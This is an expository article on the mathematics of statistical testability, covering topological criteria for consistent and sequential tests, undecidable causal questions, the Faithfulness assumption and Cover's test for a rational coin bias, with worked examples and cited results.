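The rational biases are a countable union of closed sets, since we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 by denominator and each one is a closed set by itself. The irrational biases are not a countable union of closed sets. To prove this, suppose they were the union of closed sets B₁, B₂, B₃, …, and let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of the rational biases.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Inside it, pick a rational number other than q₁. It does not belong to B₁, which contains only irrationals. Because B₁ is closed, a small closed interval around this number avoids B₁ altogether, and we can make it small enough to avoid q₁ too.
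2. Inside that interval, find a smaller closed interval that avoids both B₂ and q₂ in the same way, and continue through both lists.
3. Closed intervals nested inside one another have at least one point in common. This point differs from every q, so it is irrational, but it belongs to none of the sets B, which were supposed to contain all the irrationals.

So no test of whether a coin's bias is rational is Chernoff-consistent. A similar construction shows how badly a given test must fail. Suppose the probability that it answers "rational" tends to 1 for every rational bias. Pick a rational bias and a sample size at which this probability exceeds 99%. By continuity, it still exceeds 99% throughout a small interval around that bias. Inside the interval, pick another rational bias and a larger sample size at which the same holds, and continue, avoiding one more rational number from the list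 each time. The intervals close in on an irrational bias for which the test answers "rational" with probability above 99% at infinitely many sample sizes. (Thomas Cover's test of 1973 converges for almost all biases, but not for every one.)

A Chernoff-consistent test can exist even when every interval contains biases of both kinds, so this mixing alone does not explain the failure. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*. Suppose we know that the bias is either rational or equal to √2 plus a rational number, such as √2 − 1. Every interval again contains biases of both kinds, but now we can list all the points in each hypothesis, so a Chernoff-consistent test exists.

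That test can be extremely slow. Suppose √2 − 1, about 0.41421, is first in the list and the true bias is 29/70, about 0.41429. The n^(−1/4) cut-off shrinks to the distance between them only after about 4 × 10^16 tosses. Even a test designed for just these two values needs about 400 million tosses for 90% power at a 5% level.

### Keeping a level at every sample size

The condition is stricter if we also want a level α below 1 at every sample size. A test with such a level and power tending to 1 exists exactly when the null is closed in the parameter space, which means the alternative is open.

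If the null is not closed, some bias θ in the alternative is the limit of biases in the null. The test rejects with probability at most α under each of these biases, so by continuity Rₙ(θ) is also at most α. This holds for every n, so the power at θ never exceeds α.

If the null is closed, reject it when f is at least

√(log(2/α)/(2n))

away from every bias in the null. By Hoeffding's inequality, f strays that far from a true null bias with probability at most α, whatever n is. For α = 5% the cut-off is about 1.36/√n. A bias in the alternative lies at a positive distance from the null, and once the cut-off has dropped below half that distance, the power tends to 1.

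The set containing only 0.5 is closed, so with "fair" as the null we can establish at a 5% level that a coin is unfair. The set of unfair biases is not closed, because it includes values arbitrarily close to 0.5 but not 0.5 itself, so we cannot establish at such a level that a coin is fair.

Someone who wants positive evidence of fairness can instead ask whether the bias is within 0.01 of one half. If it is, we can establish this, because the biases that differ from 0.5 by 0.01 or more form a closed set. If the coin is exactly fair, a 5% test of the null hypothesis that the bias is in this set has 90% power after about 27,000 tosses.

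The table compares several questions, most of them from Boeken and colleagues. In the fourth column, a test must keep its level at every sample size and have power tending to 1.

| Null | Alternative | Chernoff-consistent test? | With a level at every n? | Uniformly consistent test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | irrational | no | no | no |
| rational | √2 plus a rational | yes | no | no |
| exactly 0.5 | any other bias | yes | yes | no |
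| any bias except 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| at most 0.5 | above 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| below 0.49 | above 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |

In the sixth row the assumptions exclude a bias of exactly 0.5, so each hypothesis is closed in the parameter space and either can serve as the null. If the method may also suspend judgement, it can limit the probability of both kinds of wrong answer. For example, it can answer "above" when f exceeds 0.5 by at least 1.22/√n, answer "below" when f is below 0.5 by at least that much, and give no answer otherwise. Each wrong answer then has probability at most 5% at every sample size, and for each possible bias the chance of no answer tends to 0 as the sample grows. But however large the sample, the method will probably give no answer if the bias is close enough to 0.5, so it is not uniformly consistent.

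### Distributions that samples can hardly tell apart

For data other than coin tosses, we need a notion of distance to define when a sequence of distributions converges to another one. Consider the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and a distribution that makes each of the million numbers 0, 0.000001, 0.000002, …, 0.999999 equally likely. In one sense they are as far apart as two distributions can be, since the second always produces a number from that list and the first does so with probability 0. But if an instrument cuts off its readings after six decimal places, every possible record has the same probability under both distributions.

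The weak topology treats these two distributions as close. A sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, … converges weakly to P if Pₖ(A) → P(A) for every region A whose boundary has probability 0 under P. As the grid of numbers gets finer, the grid distributions converge weakly to the uniform one. Moving a tiny probability a long way also makes little difference. If each observation from a standard normal distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being replaced by the number one billion, a sample of 1,000 is unaffected 99.9% of the time. This is one reason tests of a mean need extra assumptions. For a coin, weak convergence is convergence of the bias, so the earlier results are a special case.

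Genin and Kelly prove the general theorem for verifiability under the following assumptions. The observations are independent and identically distributed. They come from a space with a notion of distance, and a countable list of regions generates all its open regions. Every possible distribution gives probability 0 to the boundary of each region in the list, and also to the boundary of the test's acceptance region at every sample size. These conditions hold for coin tosses, and for real-valued data if every possible distribution has a density and the tests are of this kind. A hypothesis H is verifiable if, for every α > 0, some test of the null "not H" has level α at every sample size and power tending to 1. Their theorem is:

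H is verifiable if and only if H is open in the weak topology on the parameter space.

One half of the proof works as it does for the coin. Because the boundary of the acceptance region has probability 0, weak convergence makes the rejection probability continuous. The other half reduces the problem to many coin problems. Any open hypothesis is a countable union of finite combinations of claims of the form "region A has probability greater than q". For each claim, we can score an observation as heads if it falls in A and test whether the probability of heads exceeds q. If we test the first combination at level α/2, the second at α/4 and so on, the total probability of a false rejection stays below α.

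The second theorem drops the level. A method verifies H in the limit if, whenever H is true, it settles on one particular claim that implies H, in the sense that its probability of making that claim tends to 1. If H is false, the probability of each particular claim that implies H must tend to 0. Under the same assumptions:

H is verifiable in the limit if and only if H is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology.

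The hypothesis that a coin's bias is rational meets this condition. The method goes through a list of all the fractions and selects the first one that the data do not yet contradict. If the bias is rational, the method eventually settles on the right fraction. If the bias is irrational, it eventually drops each fraction it selects, but it may keep selecting new ones forever. Someone told only that the bias is "some fraction" would then never learn that this is false.

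A third theorem says that a question with a countable list of answers has a method whose probability of giving the true answer tends to 1 exactly when every answer is a countable union of closed sets. This applies to model selection. Suppose each observation is a pair (x, y), where x has a known density and y is a polynomial in x plus normal noise, and the question is the polynomial's degree. For the answer "degree 2", take the quadratics whose x² coefficient is at least 1/k in absolute value, with no coefficient larger than k in absolute value and the standard deviation of the noise between 1/k and k. Each k gives a closed set, and together these sets cover the whole answer. The same construction works for every other degree, so a consistent selection method exists even with no upper limit on the degree.

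### Exact measurements

The best-known earlier theorem is for tests that almost surely make only finitely many errors. Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, proved that two hypotheses about the distribution of independent real-valued observations have such a test if they lie in disjoint countable unions of closed sets, again in the weak topology. According to Nobel's account of the result in *Hypothesis testing for families of ergodic processes*, the converse holds if every distribution in the two hypotheses has a density f for which the integral of fᵖ is finite for some p > 1, where p may differ between distributions.

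Without a condition like this, the converse is false. Suppose a machine prints the same number between 0 and 1 forever. If we can read the number exactly, one observation tells us whether it is rational. Yet the hypothesis that it is irrational is still not a countable union of closed sets, just as in the coin example. The coin is harder because its bias shows up only gradually, in the frequency of heads.

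Boeken and colleagues drop the conditions on the distributions and restrict the tests instead. They consider an observer who can measure ever more precisely but never exactly. A test must then accept or reject only on open regions of the sample space, where some finite precision is enough to show that the sample lies inside, and it may suspend judgement elsewhere. With independent observations from any separable metric space (one in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point), a consistent test of this kind exists exactly when both hypotheses are countable unions of closed sets in the weak topology on the parameter space. The test can also have a level at every sample size exactly when the null is closed.

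The restriction matters when we ask, as Nobel does, whether a distribution has a density or gives some single value a positive probability. With exact data, we can answer "positive probability" as soon as any two observations are equal, which almost surely never happens if there is a density. But Nobel proves that no test that depends continuously on the observations can converge to the right answer in every case. Ermakov also considers a finer topology, in which convergence requires Pₖ(A) → P(A) for every measurable region A. Grid distributions do not converge to the uniform one in this sense, so this topology suits tests that can use exact values.

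Work on these conditions goes back much further. In 1958 Wassily Hoeffding and Jacob Wolfowitz gave sufficient conditions for tests with stricter requirements on stopping, and showed that in some cases they were also necessary. Lucien Le Cam and Lorraine Schwartz found necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent estimation and testing in 1960, but their conditions involve the joint distributions of samples of every size. They described the topology they used as "not very easily accessible". The later theorems are easier to apply because they refer only to the distribution of one observation.

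### Questions outside the textbook

The obstacle in the rational-bias problem also appears in questions that researchers actually ask. Devroye and Lugosi (2002), in *Almost Sure Classification of Densities*, studied which properties of a density a method can eventually decide. Nobel cites two of their findings, that a method can eventually decide whether a density has a single peak, but not whether its support is bounded, meaning that all the probability lies in some finite interval. Bounded support is like a rational bias because we can give any density with bounded support an arbitrarily faint tail, or cut off the tail of one with unbounded support very far out, and samples of a given size will hardly ever reveal the change.

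Conditional independence matters more in practice, because methods for inferring causes from observational data rely on it. Two variables X and Y are independent given Z if learning X gives no further information about Y once we know Z. Boeken and colleagues prove that when Z can vary continuously, no finite-precision test of conditional independence is consistent without further assumptions. Any joint distribution is weakly close to one that puts all its probability on finitely many points, each with a different value of Z. Z then determines both X and Y, so they are trivially independent given Z. Distributions with conditional dependence also come arbitrarily close to every distribution. An argument like the one for the irrationals then shows that the two hypotheses cannot both be countable unions of closed sets. Whether an unrestricted test with exact data could be consistent is still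 open. László Györfi and Harro Walk published such a test in 2012, but others later found a mistake in the proof.

A smoothness assumption removes the obstacle. Conditional independence becomes a closed hypothesis if a single limit, the same for all possible distributions, restricts how abruptly the distribution of X given Z = z can change with z. Under mild conditions on the sample spaces, there is then a consistent test with a level at every sample size.

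The assumptions behind causal claims may be impossible to check. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) extend the weak topology from distributions to causal models. They prove that no assumption is statistically verifiable if it is strong enough to let us work out counterfactual probabilities (what would have happened to the same case under a different treatment) from experimental ones.

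### Tests that stop when they reject

A sequential test of power one is applied as the data arrive and stops when it rejects the null. Its probability of ever stopping is at most α if the null is true, and 1 if the alternative is. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition for such a test to exist. There must be a countable list of events, each depending on finitely many observations, such that under every alternative distribution at least one event has a probability strictly above the supremum of its probability over all null distributions.

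The condition is necessary because, for any sequential test, the events "the test has stopped by observation n" satisfy it. Each has probability at most α under the null, while under any alternative their probabilities tend to 1, so they exceed α at some n.

We can build a test from the events by betting on them. Suppose an event B concerns m observations and has probability at most π under the null. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, after every block of m observations, multiplies it by 1 + λ(1 − π) if B happened and by 1 − λπ if it did not. Under the null, the money does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If B has a probability above π, the money grows exponentially in the long run for a small enough λ. Since we don't know which event will work, we split the starting money among all the events and many values of λ,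 and reject the null when the total reaches 1/α.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the gambler bets on heads with λ = 0.4. The money is multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. If the probability of heads is actually 0.6, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.020 per toss on average, and the money reaches 20 units, which means rejection at the 5% level, after about 150 tosses on average. A gambler who puts only one hundredth of the initial money on this bet needs at most about 230 more tosses on average. In general, Ramdas shows that the expected number of observations can be kept below A + B log(1/α), where the constants A and B depend on which distribution in the alternative is true. The same constants can be used for every distribution in the alternative if and only if some test with a fixed sample size has power that exceeds its largest type I error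 probability by a fixed margin throughout the alternative.

Sometimes the events need to concern several observations. If the null is the machine that prints one unknown number forever, and the alternative is any distribution that produces varying numbers, a single observation is useless, but the event "the first two numbers differ" has probability 0 under the null. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) uses mixtures to explain why a single observation is useless. If we choose the machine's number uniformly at random, one observation has the same distribution as a single draw from the uniform distribution. A test that rejects each machine with probability at most α must therefore reject the uniform distribution with probability at most α. The paper's general theorem is that, at a given sample size, a test whose lowest power exceeds its highest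 type I error probability exists exactly when the two hypotheses remain a positive distance apart after we add all mixtures and a suitable kind of limit. Whether events about two observations are always enough for a sequential test is an open question.

There is also a simple sufficient condition. In *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove that if the null is weakly compact, a single sequential test has power one against every distribution outside it. A set of distributions is weakly compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of the set. For example, the set of all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean 0.5 is weakly compact.

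Compactness is not necessary, again because measurement is exact. In one of their examples, each null distribution gives 0 with probability one half and 1/k otherwise, for some whole number k, while the alternative always gives 0. The null distributions converge weakly to the alternative as k grows, so the null is not even closed. But five observations are all exactly 0 with probability 1/32 under every null distribution, so a test that rejects the null when this happens has a level of about 3% and power 1. An observer who could not distinguish 0 from a sufficiently small 1/k would have no such test.

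### Dependent data

When observations depend on one another, much of the theory concerns stationary ergodic processes. A process is stationary if shifting the starting time does not change any probabilities, and it is ergodic if the frequency of every pattern in one endless run almost surely equals its probability. Ergodicity ensures that a single run can eventually reveal the distribution, but it sets no limit on how long that takes.

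A sequence of ergodic processes can converge to one that is not ergodic. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s and switches from one digit to the other with probability 1/k at each step. For every k, both digits have a long-run frequency of one half. In the limit, the machine never switches, so it prints only 0s or only 1s, and one run is no longer enough to determine the distribution. Nobel's sufficient condition for a convergent test therefore requires closed sets that contain only ergodic processes, and a bound on how far probability can shift towards infinity. Any two disjoint countable lists of ergodic processes meet this condition.

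*A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (2009) shows when a hypothesis about a finite-valued ergodic process can be tested against all other ergodic processes. The test must keep the probability of a type I error at or below a chosen level at every sample size, and almost surely make only finitely many type II errors. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, and such a test exists if and only if every limit of null processes is a mixture of processes in the null. The hypothesis that a process is Markov of order k, meaning that the next value depends only on the previous k values, meets this condition. In the machine example, the limit is a mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", both of which are Markov.

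Some ordinary questions have no convergent test in this setting. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (2008) reports that no consistent test can decide whether two stationary ergodic sequences have the same distribution, even if they contain only 0s and 1s. But if we know that two sequences have different distributions and that a third has the same distribution as one of them, a method can almost surely identify which one. Gusztáv Morvai and Benjamin Weiss showed that a method can also decide whether a single stationary ergodic sequence is independent and identically distributed, and *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) obtains the same result in another way.

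Testing whether two sequences are independent is harder. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* proves that no test can keep a fixed level at every sample size and almost surely detect every dependence, although such a test exists if the null contains only Markov processes of a fixed order. It left open whether a test without a fixed level could converge. Yao (2026) proves in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* that none can, even for sequences of 0s and 1s. If a test's power tends to 1 for every dependent pair of sequences, the limit superior of the test's false rejection probability is at least one half for some independent pair.

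The proof uses sequences that alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose one coin flip decides whether two sequences both run 0101… or both run 1010…. They are dependent, since each determines the other. Now take two independent sequences, each repeating a very long cycle that alternates except at one place, where two 0s meet. In a sample much shorter than the cycles, both will probably alternate without a break, and about half the time they will match. The sample then looks the same as if one coin flip had set both sequences. A test that almost always detects the dependence in the first pair at this sample size will therefore wrongly report dependence in the second pair about half the time. Yao combines such pairs, with longer and longer cycles, into one independent pair that misleads the test at infinitely many sample sizes.

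Yao also reports his earlier result that some pairs of hypotheses about stationary ergodic processes have a Chernoff-consistent test but no test that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. This cannot happen with independent and identically distributed data.

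## What can be asked of a method when none converges in every possible case?

Two rival hypotheses can allow the same distribution, P. Under P, a method's chance of giving the first answer and its chance of giving the second add up to at most 1 at every sample size. They cannot both tend to 1, so the method fails to converge to the truth under at least one of the hypotheses. This obstacle is worse than the one for rational biases, because even someone who knew P exactly could not tell which hypothesis was true, whereas someone who knew a bias exactly would know whether it was rational.

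Questions about causes often have this form, because each possible world includes a causal structure as well as a distribution. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and causes Y through the equation Y = 0.6X + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.64 and independent of X. Then Y also has variance 1, and its correlation with X is 0.6. If instead Y has a standard normal distribution and causes X through the equation X = 0.6Y + noise, where the noise has the same distribution and is independent of Y, the joint distribution of X and Y is the same. But if somebody sets X to 2, the mean of Y rises to 1.2 in the first world and stays at 0 in the second. The direction of causation between two correlated normal variables therefore cannot be determined from passive observation alone.

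### Effects that cancel

With three variables, even the question of which ones are directly connected can be undecidable. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be independent standard normal noise terms, and suppose that

X = N₁, Y = X + N₂, Z = Y − X + N₃.

X raises Z through Y and lowers it directly by the same amount. Substituting for Y gives Z = N₂ + N₃, so X and Z are independent.

X and Z would also be independent if they were separate causes of Y. Suppose X has variance 1, Z has variance 2, and Y = X + ½Z + noise with variance ½. In both worlds the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 2, Y has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, and X and Z have a covariance of 0. These numbers determine a normal distribution with mean 0, so both worlds have the same distribution. Yet raising Y by one unit raises Z by one unit on average in the first world and does not change Z in the second.

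*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) recalls a medical example that Germund Hesslow gave in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause it. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis no more often than women who don't.

*The Hard Problem of Theory Choice* (Lin 2019) gives a version with three variables, each 0 or 1. X is 1 with probability 0.5, and Y is 1 with probability 0.2 if X = 1 and 0.8 if X = 0. The probability that Z = 1 is 1/2 if X and Y are both 1, 3/4 if only X is, 7/8 if only Y is, and 0 if neither is. Z is then 1 with probability 0.7 whatever the value of X. A policy that forces Y to be 0 raises the chance that Z = 0 from 30% to 62.5% if Y is a cause of Z, but leaves it at 30% if X and Z are separate causes of Y.

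The best-known way to exclude such cases is the Faithfulness assumption. It builds on the Markov condition, which says that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its immediate causes. A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles, entails a conditional independence if that independence holds in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for the graph. Faithfulness then says:

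The true distribution has no conditional independencies except those that the true causal graph entails.

In the cancellation examples, X and Z are independent even though the graph, with arrows from X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, entails no independencies. Faithfulness therefore excludes this world. It allows the other world, where the graph entails that X and Z are independent.

Some violations of faithfulness can be detected from data. Suppose X affects Z through two intermediate variables, A and then B, and a direct effect again cancels this one. Then X and B are independent given A, and A and Z are independent given X and B. Any faithful graph with these independencies would have to connect X to Z through A and B in a way that makes X and Z dependent. But X and Z are independent, so no graph is faithful to the distribution. In the three-variable case, the violation can't be detected this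 way because another graph is faithful to the distribution.

### Stronger assumptions

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed in 1993 that if Faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, some methods converge to the true graph as far as the conditional independencies determine it. Assuming Faithfulness does not settle whether X causes Y or Y causes X when both are normally distributed, because both possibilities satisfy it.

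Assuming that the noise is *not* normal does settle the causal direction. Suppose X and the noise N are both uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, with error X − Y/2. If Y caused X in a linear model, this error would be independent of Y, but it depends on Y. When Y is close to 2, X and N must both be close to 1, so the error is close to 0. When Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that with linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes, the distribution determines every causal direction, even without Faithfulness.

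Genin's *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (2021) compares what methods can achieve with and without hidden common causes. The table covers the direction of causation between two observed variables when effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

| | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| With Faithfulness | convergence, with a bound on wrong answers at every n | convergence, but no such bound |
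| Without Faithfulness | convergence, with a bound on wrong answers at every n | no convergent method |

The bound in the left column keeps the probability of reporting a wrong direction at or below any chosen α, if the method may suspend judgement. A method can meet this standard when the question is whether a coin's bias is above or below one half and the assumptions exclude exactly one half.

To prove that hidden causes rule out such a bound, Genin starts from a world where X causes Y, there are no hidden causes, and each noise term is the sum of a normal and a non-normal part. He then constructs a sequence of worlds in which Y causes X and two hidden causes affect both. In world m, one hidden cause is almost normal. The other affects X through Y with strength 1 and directly with strength −1 + 1/m, so its total effect on X is 1/m. Since 1/m is never 0, every world in the sequence is faithful.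 As m grows, the joint distribution of X and Y converges to their distribution in the starting world.

A convergent method must report "X causes Y" in the first world with probability above 95% once the sample is large enough. For any such sample size, under a mild technical condition on the method, the probability is also above 95% in worlds far enough along the sequence, where the report is false. With more data, the method must reverse its answer in those worlds.

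Genin suggests several extra assumptions that might restore the bound. One is that no noise term has a normal component, meaning that none is the sum of a normal variable and an independent remainder. He finds this almost as plausible as assuming that the noise is not normal. A slightly stronger condition on every linear combination of the noise terms does restore the bound.

### Coarser answers

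Another response is to ask a method to identify only the Markov equivalence class of a causal graph, not the graph itself. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they entail the same conditional independencies. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) gives a criterion for equivalence due to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. The graphs must connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet, and any two graphs that meet both conditions are equivalent.

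The three graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z are equivalent, because each entails only that X and Z are independent given Y. The graph X → Y ← Z has an unshielded collider and is the only member of its class. With three variables, there are 25 graphs in 11 classes. Some classes are of little practical use. With two variables, for example, someone who learns the class may know only that one variable causes the other, but not which. But someone who learns that the graph is X → Y ← Z knows that changing Y will not change Z.

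Faithfulness is still needed with coarser answers, because the two graphs in the cancellation example belong to different classes but share distributions. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables entails no independencies, so it can produce any distribution, including every one that another graph can produce. Without further assumptions, then, a method for answering a question about the graph can converge in every case only if the answer is the same for all graphs.

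### Cover's test for a rational mean

A third response is to accept some failures but keep them rare. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, took this approach to the question of whether a coin's bias is rational. No test of that question converges at every bias, and even one that usually converges seems unlikely to exist, because the observed frequency of heads is always rational and every interval around it contains both rational and irrational biases.

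The test uses a numbered list of all the fractions from 0 to 1. It makes its jth decision after n = j⁶ tosses, as follows:

1. Take all numbers within δ of the observed frequency, where δ is slightly more than √(log log n/(2n)).
2. Find the first fraction on the list that lies in this interval.
3. If it is among the first j fractions, announce that it is the bias. Otherwise, announce that the bias is irrational. Keep this answer until the next decision.

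By the law of the iterated logarithm, the interval almost surely contains the true bias from some point on. If the bias is a fraction, the interval eventually becomes too narrow to contain any earlier fraction on the list as well. Once j has also reached the true fraction's place on the list, the test outputs that fraction and never changes its answer.

If the bias is irrational, then from some point on the jth decision can be wrong only if the bias lies within about 2δ of one of the first j fractions. The biases that close to one of these fractions have a total length of at most about 4jδ. This bound is about 5% of the interval from 0 to 1 after a million tosses (j = 10) and about 0.05% after a trillion (j = 100). The lengths have a finite sum over all j, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the biases that are this close for infinitely many j have total length 0 (measure zero). At all other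 irrational biases, the test almost surely makes only finitely many errors.

Cover also tried the idea on numbers revealed one decimal digit at a time. After n digits, his rule accepted a matching fraction only if it was among the first 9ⁿ on the list. After one digit of 1/7 (0.1), the first match was 1/6 in 13th place, beyond the limit of 9, so the rule wrongly classified the number as irrational. After five digits, the first match was 1/7 in 18th place, and the rule accepted it. After five digits of e/10, the first match was 109/401 in place 79,911, beyond the limit of 59,049, so the rule correctly classified the number as irrational.

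Cover read this as a refinement of Ockham's razor, under which one accepts the simplest explanation unless it is too complex for the precision of the data. Armand Wyler had recently proposed a formula for the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The formula was built from powers of π and a few whole numbers, and it agreed with experiment to one part in a million. Cover argued that physicists should reject it unless it came well within the first million formulas on a list drawn up without knowledge of the measured value, and he doubted that it would. More precise measurements have since ruled the formula out.

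Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extend the result to some sets of means that are too large to list. Leshem (2026), in *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, extends it by identifying the sets of rational means that a computer program can recognise from data with only finitely many errors. They are exactly the sets for which a program given the exact mean, as a fraction, can settle on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind.

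### Convergence almost everywhere

For causal questions, one can likewise ask where a method should fail to converge. In Lin's example, suppose the probabilities for X and Y are fixed and only the three nonzero probabilities for Z can vary. Call these p₁, p₂ and p₃, in the order given above. If Y is a cause of Z, they can take any values from 0 to 1, so the possible worlds form a cube. If X and Z are separate causes of Y, then X and Z must be independent, which requires p₃ = p₁/4 + p₂, so the possible worlds form part of a plane. The cube contains a copy of this piece of plane, and each world in the copy has the same distribution as its counterpart under the other hypothesis. A method can converge to the truth in at most one world of each pair.

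Methods that assume Faithfulness give up convergence in the worlds that make up the copy inside the cube. The usual defence is that the copy has no volume, so the assumption excludes almost nothing. Lin replies that this doesn't explain why we should give up those worlds rather than others. We could keep one point of the copy and instead give up its counterpart under the other hypothesis. The excluded worlds would still be negligible within each hypothesis, and some method would converge in all the rest.

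His alternative is to leave every world in the parameter space and set standards that a method can still meet. A set of worlds is nowhere dense in a hypothesis if every open region of the hypothesis contains a smaller open region with no members of the set. A plane in a cube is an example. Distance between worlds under the same hypothesis is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The standards are:

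- *Almost everywhere*: within each hypothesis, the worlds where the method does not converge form a nowhere dense set.
- *Maximal domain*: no other method converges in all the same worlds and in some further ones.
- *Local uniformity*: if the method converges in a world, it converges uniformly on some open region around that world within the same hypothesis.

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, prove the general theorem. It concerns any fixed, finite set of two or more categorical variables, with independent and identically distributed observations and the Markov condition but no Faithfulness assumption. The possible answers are the equivalence classes of graphs. The theorem says:

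1. No method converges in every world.
2. Some method meets all three standards.
3. Every method that meets all three converges in every faithful world, and fails to converge in every unfaithful world that shares its distribution with a faithful one.

Lin gives a short proof of the last part for the cube. Suppose a method converges almost everywhere and with local uniformity, and also converges in a world s₀ on the copy inside the cube.

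1. By local uniformity, it converges uniformly on some ball around s₀ in the cube.
2. Let s₁ be the world with the same distribution as s₀ in which X and Z are separate causes of Y. Since the method converges almost everywhere, it converges in some world s₂ under this hypothesis, as close to s₁ as we like.
3. Let s₃ be the world in the cube with the same distribution as s₂. It lies inside the ball if s₂ is close enough to s₁. But the method's probability of answering "separate causes" tends to 1 in s₂ and therefore also in s₃, where that answer is false. This contradicts step 1.

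A stronger version of the theorem uses minimal graphs. A graph is minimal if every graph that entails all of its independencies and at least one more also entails an independency that does not hold in the true distribution. A method that meets the three standards cannot converge in worlds where the true graph is not minimal. It must converge in worlds where the true graph is minimal and every other minimal graph is equivalent to it. In the remaining worlds, some such methods converge and others do not.

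The theorem measures failures within each hypothesis. A method that always answers "Y is a cause of Z" converges uniformly over the whole cube, including the copy of the plane. It fails in every world where X and Z are separate causes, but these worlds produce only a thin slice of the distributions that the cube allows. If we counted distributions without regard to hypotheses, this method would succeed almost everywhere. Such counting would also favour always calling a coin unfair, which is right for every bias but one. A test has to be able to find either hypothesis true, so it is reasonable to measure failures within each one. But doing so protects the simpler graph in a way that counting all distributions together would not.

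### Is "almost all" good enough?

A set can be small in measure but large in topology. Some tests of whether a coin's bias is rational, including Cover's, answer "rational" with probability tending to 1 at every rational bias. For any such test and any m, the biases at which this probability exceeds 1/2 at some sample size n ≥ m form an open set, because the probability is continuous in the bias, and this set contains every rational bias. The biases that belong to these sets for every m are those at which the probability exceeds 1/2 at infinitely many sample sizes, so the test fails to converge at every irrational bias among them.

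The complement of such an intersection of dense open sets is meagre, meaning that it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Meagre sets count as small in topology. Cover's test converges at all biases except a set of measure zero, but the biases at which it converges form a meagre set, so in the topological sense it fails at almost all biases.

A nowhere dense set can also have nearly full measure. We can build one by listing the fractions from 0 to 1 and removing an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. The removed intervals cover at most 1% of this range, but every open interval within it contains a fraction and so loses a whole subinterval, which makes the remaining set nowhere dense. If we chose a bias uniformly at random, a method that failed on exactly this set would fail with probability at least 99%.

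The two standards agree on Faithfulness. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that for a given graph over discrete variables, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that they are also nowhere dense, without assuming a particular form for the distributions. Measure can naturally be read as probability, but Ibeling and Icard note that critics object to its dependence on the choice of measure. Topology avoids that choice but needs a suitable notion of closeness. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, an earlier draft of their paper, prefer topology because local uniformity is a topological idea.

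A more practical objection is that the exceptions may be common. They have probability zero only if the distribution of causal strengths doesn't favour them, and some systems exist in order to make effects cancel. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) gives the example of control systems, which hold a variable steady against disturbances and occur throughout the life and social sciences. These systems can show practically no correlation between variables with strong causal connections, and this remains true when their parameters change.

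Take a heating system that adjusts its output to the weather. Let X be the outdoor temperature, Y the heating output and Z the indoor temperature, all measured from their averages in suitable units, with

Y = −X + N₂, Z = X + Y + N₃.

Again Z = N₂ + N₃, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather. A method that assumes Faithfulness will eventually conclude that indoor and outdoor temperature are separate causes of the heating output. It will therefore predict that turning off the heating leaves the house just as warm. The data are more misleading when the heating system is better engineered.

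One reply is that real controllers are imperfect. If the cancellation is not exact, faithfulness holds and the method will eventually be right, although a near-cancellation can take an enormous sample to detect. This answers the objection about the limit, but any particular data set may still be too small for the method to get the right answer.

Every method must fail in one world of each pair, so failing when the heating perfectly offsets the weather is not a special fault of any method. A method that converged there would fail in the world where the temperatures really are separate causes. Lin's theorem identifies which failures to accept if we want the three standards and know nothing more about the system. It does not show that those failures are improbable or harmless.

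We often know more. Somebody who knows that a building has a thermostat can add this to the background assumptions, which changes the parameter space. If the assumptions guarantee that Y affects Z, they rule out the rival world, and there is no reason to give up the true one.

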